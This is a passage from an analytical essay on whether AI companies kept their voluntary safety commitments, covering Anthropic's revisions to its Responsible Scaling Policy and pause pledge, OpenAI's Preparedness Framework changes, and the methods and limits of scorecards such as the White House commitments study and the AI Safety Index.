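| February 2026 | Replaced the unconditional pause undertaking with plans, recommendations and promises that depend on rivals | At ASL-4, which the company had not reached |
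| July 2026 | Clarified that its threshold for automated AI research isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing | Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 |

Anthropic gave reasons for these changes, and some are good. A three-month cycle had led its staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard because the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and few employees could steal a model anyway. Even so, narrowing a security standard in the month it first applies looks bad, and a company that does it should expect outsiders to ask whether it could have met the old one.

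#### The 2026 rewrite and its critics

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) was a much larger change. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It also calls its published safety goals "not hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post on the same day. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to put some of the higher-level safeguards in place. It cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Its main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would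 set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

The company also said that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. The company deserves some credit for this, since weak definitions would have let it keep the promise on paper, and outsiders would have found that much harder to notice.

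Critics replied that the commitment had been valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of "basically giving up on hard commitments" and said it would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause, so hostile readers were not the only ones who read it that way.

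The most damaging evidence concerns what Anthropic's staff told people. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, concedes that it had been easy to think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic responded that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had asked because of the earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. He wrote that staff had contrasted that vague assurance with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold them to.

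#### Did Anthropic reserve the right to change it?

A promise is weaker when the promisor has reserved the right to amend it, but that right has limits. An observer should check what kinds of change the right covered, what procedure it required, and whether the promisor used it before the promise came due.

There is no good case that Anthropic broke the letter of its pause commitment. From the start, it had reserved the right to change its policy. It wrote in the 2023 version that the framework would "evolve over time", and required its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It also made the main change before it had reached the levels at which the strictest safeguards would apply.

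In the same 2023 document, Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting some tests. It could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. By October 2024 it had added a milder exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it relied on neither exception. It wrote that the situation where rivals race ahead of a developer that has paused "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

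So a reader in 2023 had fair warning that the details would change, but much less warning that Anthropic would drop the unconditional pause. Anthropic knew that many people treated the pause as fixed, and according to the critic, its own employees encouraged this belief. On this evidence, Anthropic kept the letter of its policy but gave up a central part of its spirit. It did so openly and gave reasons. It did not break a promise to pause, because the condition for pausing had not been met, but the change was more than a routine update to a living document.

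#### What remains of the pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances. One is when it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can largely automate AI research, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. It concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies, so outsiders will rarely be able to show that it should have delayed and didn't.

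On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

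Three weeks later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

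The delay is close to what the 2023 policy would have required, but press accounts describe it as voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which suggests that the promise to delay when in the lead didn't apply. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted the industry to slow down. The delay is evidence that Anthropic still takes the old policy's purpose seriously, but it doesn't restore the old promise, because the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

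#### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI addressed the same worry by including an exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. OpenAI said it might lower the safeguards it requires if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

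OpenAI reasoned that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, holding back its own model prevents less harm. Critics objected that the clause lets the least careful company lower everyone's standards, and that OpenAI decides for itself whether most of the conditions are met. Both points have force, but a customer or government could read the clause before relying on the framework. If OpenAI used the clause and followed its conditions, it would break neither the letter of the 2025 framework nor any purpose a reader could have taken from it. If it lowered its safeguards without publicly acknowledging it, it would break the letter, and outsiders could establish that fairly easily.

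Adding the clause was a revision too, so the same test applies to it. OpenAI had labelled its first framework, from December 2023, a "beta" and a living document, and had thereby reserved wide freedom to change it.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that it did so after its Astra model neared the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the level at which the 2025 text called for a halt to development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted that month, OpenAI described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. Two weeks later, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

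The timing is suspicious, as it was when Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, but it doesn't prove anything. A company that has just suffered a serious breach ought to revise its rules, and OpenAI was also adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent, which is a large burden to take on just for show. Comparing the April 2025 halt clause with its replacement, and checking whether Astra would have triggered the original, would test the suspicion.

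### Does "spirit" let accusers invent terms?

Companies can reasonably object to being accused of breaking the spirit of a commitment. They choose their words carefully, often with lawyers, and are then told that the spirit of those words required much more. If that is allowed, there is no limit to what a promise can be said to require. The 2017 charge against Iran shows that this danger is real.

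The procedure excludes most invented terms. An accuser has to show the commitment's purpose with evidence from when it was made, which rules out aims they thought of later. A term that one side proposed and the other refused can't be brought back as part of the commitment's spirit. The promisor must also have had reason to know how the other side understood its words, so a hope the other side kept to itself isn't binding. These rules stop companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as their critics, from inventing a convenient purpose afterwards.

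One can describe a promise's purpose broadly or narrowly. A promise to test models before release might be meant for "safety", or "to find dangerous abilities before the public can use them". A critic could use the first description to condemn nearly anything they dislike. An observer should use the narrowest purpose that explains why the clause is there. For the Seoul commitments, that is enough to criticise Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody has established what companies privately undertook at Bletchley Park, so an observer can't use this test to show that they broke the spirit of that undertaking.

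Sometimes two narrow purposes fit a commitment equally well. A promise to pause might be meant to keep one company's models safe or to reduce the danger from the whole industry, and much of the argument about Anthropic's rewrite is over which purpose the original served. Anthropic's 2024 description, a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, is only about its own models, which favours the critics. Where the evidence from the time doesn't favour either side, the observer should report whether the letter was broken and make no finding about the spirit.

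## Scoring whether pledges were kept from public evidence

An observer judging a single promise can consider both its wording and its intent. Researchers comparing many companies usually turn the promises into a checklist and count the items each company has satisfied. Readers can easily mistake the resulting percentage for the share of promises the company kept.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the most thorough attempt to score from public evidence whether companies kept their pledges. It scores companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. It covers the seven companies that signed in July 2023, the eight that joined that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

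### From eight commitments to 480 answers

The researchers split the commitments into 30 items, each taken from a phrase in the White House text, and scored each company yes or no on each one. The averages below come from the full version of the study.

| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find flaws ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
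| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

They accepted only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, including model cards, research papers, policies and blog posts. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. A yes means they found company documents that met their criteria. A no can mean that the company did nothing, did something they thought insufficient, or did everything required without publishing it.

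OpenAI had the highest score, with 25 of the 30 items, or 83.3 percent. Apple had the lowest, with four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged about 40 percent. The original seven signatories also did better than the September group. Wang and colleagues think this may be because the commitments suited the original signatories' businesses better. If so, a high score may partly reflect things a company would have done anyway. For example, every company got a yes for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies also do to advertise them.

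When an item concerned a particular model, the researchers used the company's flagship. The July 2023 text covers only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so some flagships may fall outside it. Microsoft's flagship was Phi-4, a small model, so a strict reader could argue that Microsoft had promised nothing about it.

### How a vague sentence became yes-or-no items

The seventh commitment, on societal risks, is among the vaguest. The researchers scored it in five steps:

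1. **Take the text.** Companies "commit generally" to five things: stronger trust and safety teams, progress in AI safety research, better privacy, the protection of children and proactive management of AI's risks.
2. **Split it.** The first four became one item each. Managing risks got no item of its own.
3. **Write a criterion.** To pass the first item, a company must name a trust and safety team and show that it has empowered the team to address risks.
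4. **Look for evidence.** OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.
5. **Answer yes or no.** OpenAI got a no. Only Google and Inflection got a yes.

Another coder could have made different judgments at nearly every step. One who gave more weight to a team's function than its name might have credited OpenAI's committee. The criterion also differs between the main text, where a company can pass by giving its team either resources or authority, and the appendix, where it must give both.

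On the item about protecting children, Meta got a yes for working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. A coder who weighed both might have answered no.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the agreement corrected for chance is roughly 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The whole group settled the other 117 answers by discussion. Each item is worth 3.3 points in a company's score, so a small difference between two companies can depend on one debatable answer.

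In at least one place the checklist is stricter than the companies' pledge. They promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report flaws, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". On the ordinary meaning of "or", doing either would keep the promise, but the researchers scored each option as a separate item. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each passed one and so scored 50 percent. Accepting either option would raise the average for this commitment from 34 to 50 percent.

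### Why the published averages differ

The full version of the study gives an average of 52.3 percent, or 251 yes answers out of 480. The results section of Wang and colleagues' conference version gives 53.3 percent, or 256 yes answers. That version's abstract gives 54 percent, which matches neither count and looks like a mistake.

Comparing the tables explains the five extra answers. Three are for Palantir, on protecting model weights. The researchers give Palantir zero for this commitment in the full version's main table, but full marks by default in the appendix because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. The other two are for sharing information, and one seems to be Salesforce's, for belonging to an industry group called the AI Alliance.

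Palantir's marks also explain why the average for protecting model weights is 17 percent in some places and 23 percent in others. The conference version gives the higher average but still states that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. If Palantir gets full marks, only ten scored zero. It would make more sense to leave Palantir out, since a company without frontier models can neither keep nor break a promise to protect their weights. The average for the other fifteen is 18 percent, so the finding that companies documented little about weight security holds whichever average is used.

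The same kind of default inflates the score for marking AI-made content. Most companies passed, but many did so because their flagship models don't produce audio or images. The average was 92 percent for all companies, but 84 percent for those whose models do produce them.

The 52 percent average also depends on weighting. It counts every item equally, so public reporting, with seven items, has more than three times the influence of rewarding outsiders, with two. Counting each commitment equally lowers the average to 48 percent, so the method can't support a summary more precise than "about half."

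### When missing evidence counts as failure

The study's central weakness is that it relies on public evidence, so a company gets no credit for a promise it keeps in private.

| Company | Promises kept | Promises it says it kept | Score if silence counts as failure | Score if unknowns are left out | Range if unknowns could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0% | None | 0–100% |
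| B | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 40–100% |
| C | 1 | 4 | 80% | 100% | 80–100% |

Company A kept all its promises but comes last under the study's rule. Leaving out promises with unknown outcomes would not be better, because company B could then get a perfect score by publishing only its successes. Reporting a range of possible scores is fairer to A and B because it shows how little outsiders know. None of the three methods reveals that company C lied about three promises. That would require evidence from someone other than the company, and the study excluded such evidence.

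The best argument for counting silence as failure is that the companies had promised to report publicly. The sixth commitment covers capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. A company that published nothing on these subjects broke this commitment, even if it wrote reports privately. The exception is evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which companies had to publish only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

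This defence covers seven of the 30 items. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies did not promise to publish evidence about the other commitments. They argue that judging companies on public evidence is still appropriate because the commitments were prominent and public, and the companies had said they supported transparency. Those are good reasons to ask a company for evidence, but they don't show that a company that declined to provide it broke its commitment.

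A lack of public evidence is still informative for some of the other items. A reward scheme for reporting flaws can't work if nobody has heard of it, so failing to find one is good evidence that it doesn't exist. Missing evidence is less telling for the protection of model weights, because a company has security reasons not to describe how it watches its own staff. But those reasons don't justify disclosing nothing, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three items on weight security, and each item was documented by at least one company.

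Sharing information with governments is the hardest item to score fairly. To pass, a company has to share information that isn't public, but the researchers need public evidence that it did so. Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed, based on their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. A company with an equally good but unannounced agreement would have failed.

The weakest result is that companies publicly documented 8 of 48 items on weight security. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they kept 17 percent of their promise to protect model weights.

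### Partial credit in G7 and election research

Governments seem to keep their promises more often than AI companies do, but much of the gap could come from how promises are scored. The G7 Research Group, a Toronto project that identifies commitments in communiqués, gives a country +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply. It converts the average into a percentage by adding one and dividing by two. G7 members have a long-run average of about 75% on the commitments the group selects for assessment.

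Researchers who study election pledges also usually allow for partial fulfilment. In a 2009 review of earlier studies, François Pétry and Benoît Collette found that parties had kept about two-thirds of their pledges on average. Thomson and colleagues found that parties governing alone kept more of their pledges than those sharing power.

Imagine a company or government that fully keeps five of its ten promises and partly keeps the other five. It would get the following scores:

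- 50 percent if each promise gets a yes or no and only full compliance passes;
- 75 percent on the G7 scale, because the average of five +1s and five 0s is 0.5;
- 100 percent if the researcher counts promises that were "at least partly" fulfilled.

The first two figures are close to the actual averages for AI companies and the G7, even though the conduct in the example is the same. The two averages are therefore not directly comparable, but this doesn't prove that AI companies are as reliable as governments.

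The evidence also differs. A government that promises to cut a tax has to pass a law and publish a budget, so a researcher can usually find out what happened even without ministers' cooperation. There was no comparable record of how AI companies protected their model weights in 2024.

### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments avoid part of this problem because the companies also promised to publish. The text, quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, commits each company to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework" before the next summit, in February 2025. A company that had published no framework by then had missed the deadline, regardless of what it was doing in private.

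A 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had published such frameworks. Sixteen companies made the commitment at Seoul and four joined later, so about 60 percent had published one. The count shows that the documents exist, but not whether they are any good or whether the companies follow them.

Trackers that also judge the contents have to interpret the promise. On 19 February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". This could mean that they missed every component or at least one of them. Only the second can be true of Meta, which had published a framework a week before the summit. A reader who took the first meaning would think Meta had done no more than a company that had published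 nothing.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known current scorecard, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), measures more than whether companies kept their promises. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every subject. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

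Most of the indicators cover good practice, such as running safety tests and protecting whistleblowers, whether or not the company promised it. One of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for declining to make a promise. That may be fair in a safety ranking, but an F in the index does not mean that the company broke a promise.

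Headlines about the index sometimes suggest otherwise. The institute's announcement of the previous edition, by Cumming (2025), was titled *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The July 2026 edition does report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding and correctly described the companies as weakening commitments. As with Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy, an observer would need to check each company's old wording before calling the change a breach.

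The Future of Life Institute deals with missing evidence partly by leaving subjects out. It doesn't grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. This avoids penalizing a company for legitimate secrecy, but a company with terrible security also loses no points on that subject. For the subjects it does grade, the institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

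The experts also decide for themselves how much each indicator matters within a subject. This lets them ignore trivial items, which isn't possible with a fixed checklist, but outsiders can't recalculate the grades as they can with the White House study.

The nonprofit SaferAI also rates the quality of companies' safety frameworks, including how they identify, measure and treat risks and who is responsible for doing so. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, but has its own experts assign the grades. Poor marks from both projects are therefore not fully independent evidence that a framework is weak. Both also judge what the company wrote rather than whether it followed through.

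### How companies respond to being scored

Companies can fill some of the gaps by answering questions. The Future of Life Institute sent each company 35 questions in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Replying is one of the indicators, so not replying lowers a company's score, and the score can fall further if the experts lack evidence that a reply would have supplied. xAI, which had replied for the previous edition, fell from fourth place to seventh. Its missing reply may have contributed, but the experts also criticised its safety testing and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

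Some companies publish their own accounts of what they have done. Wang and colleagues recommend Anthropic's page, which lists its voluntary commitments and its actions on each, as a model for others, but they don't treat such accounts as proof. Meta said it had kept the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers counted this as public reporting, because their criterion for information sharing required more than publicly available material. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but didn't say that it covered the company's AI systems, so the researchers scored it as a no.

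Salesforce could have resolved this with one sentence about the programme's scope. The researchers propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part and what they changed because of the commitment. With such a report, company A in the example above could get credit for the promises it had kept. Catching company C would still require an auditor or a government tester with access to its records.
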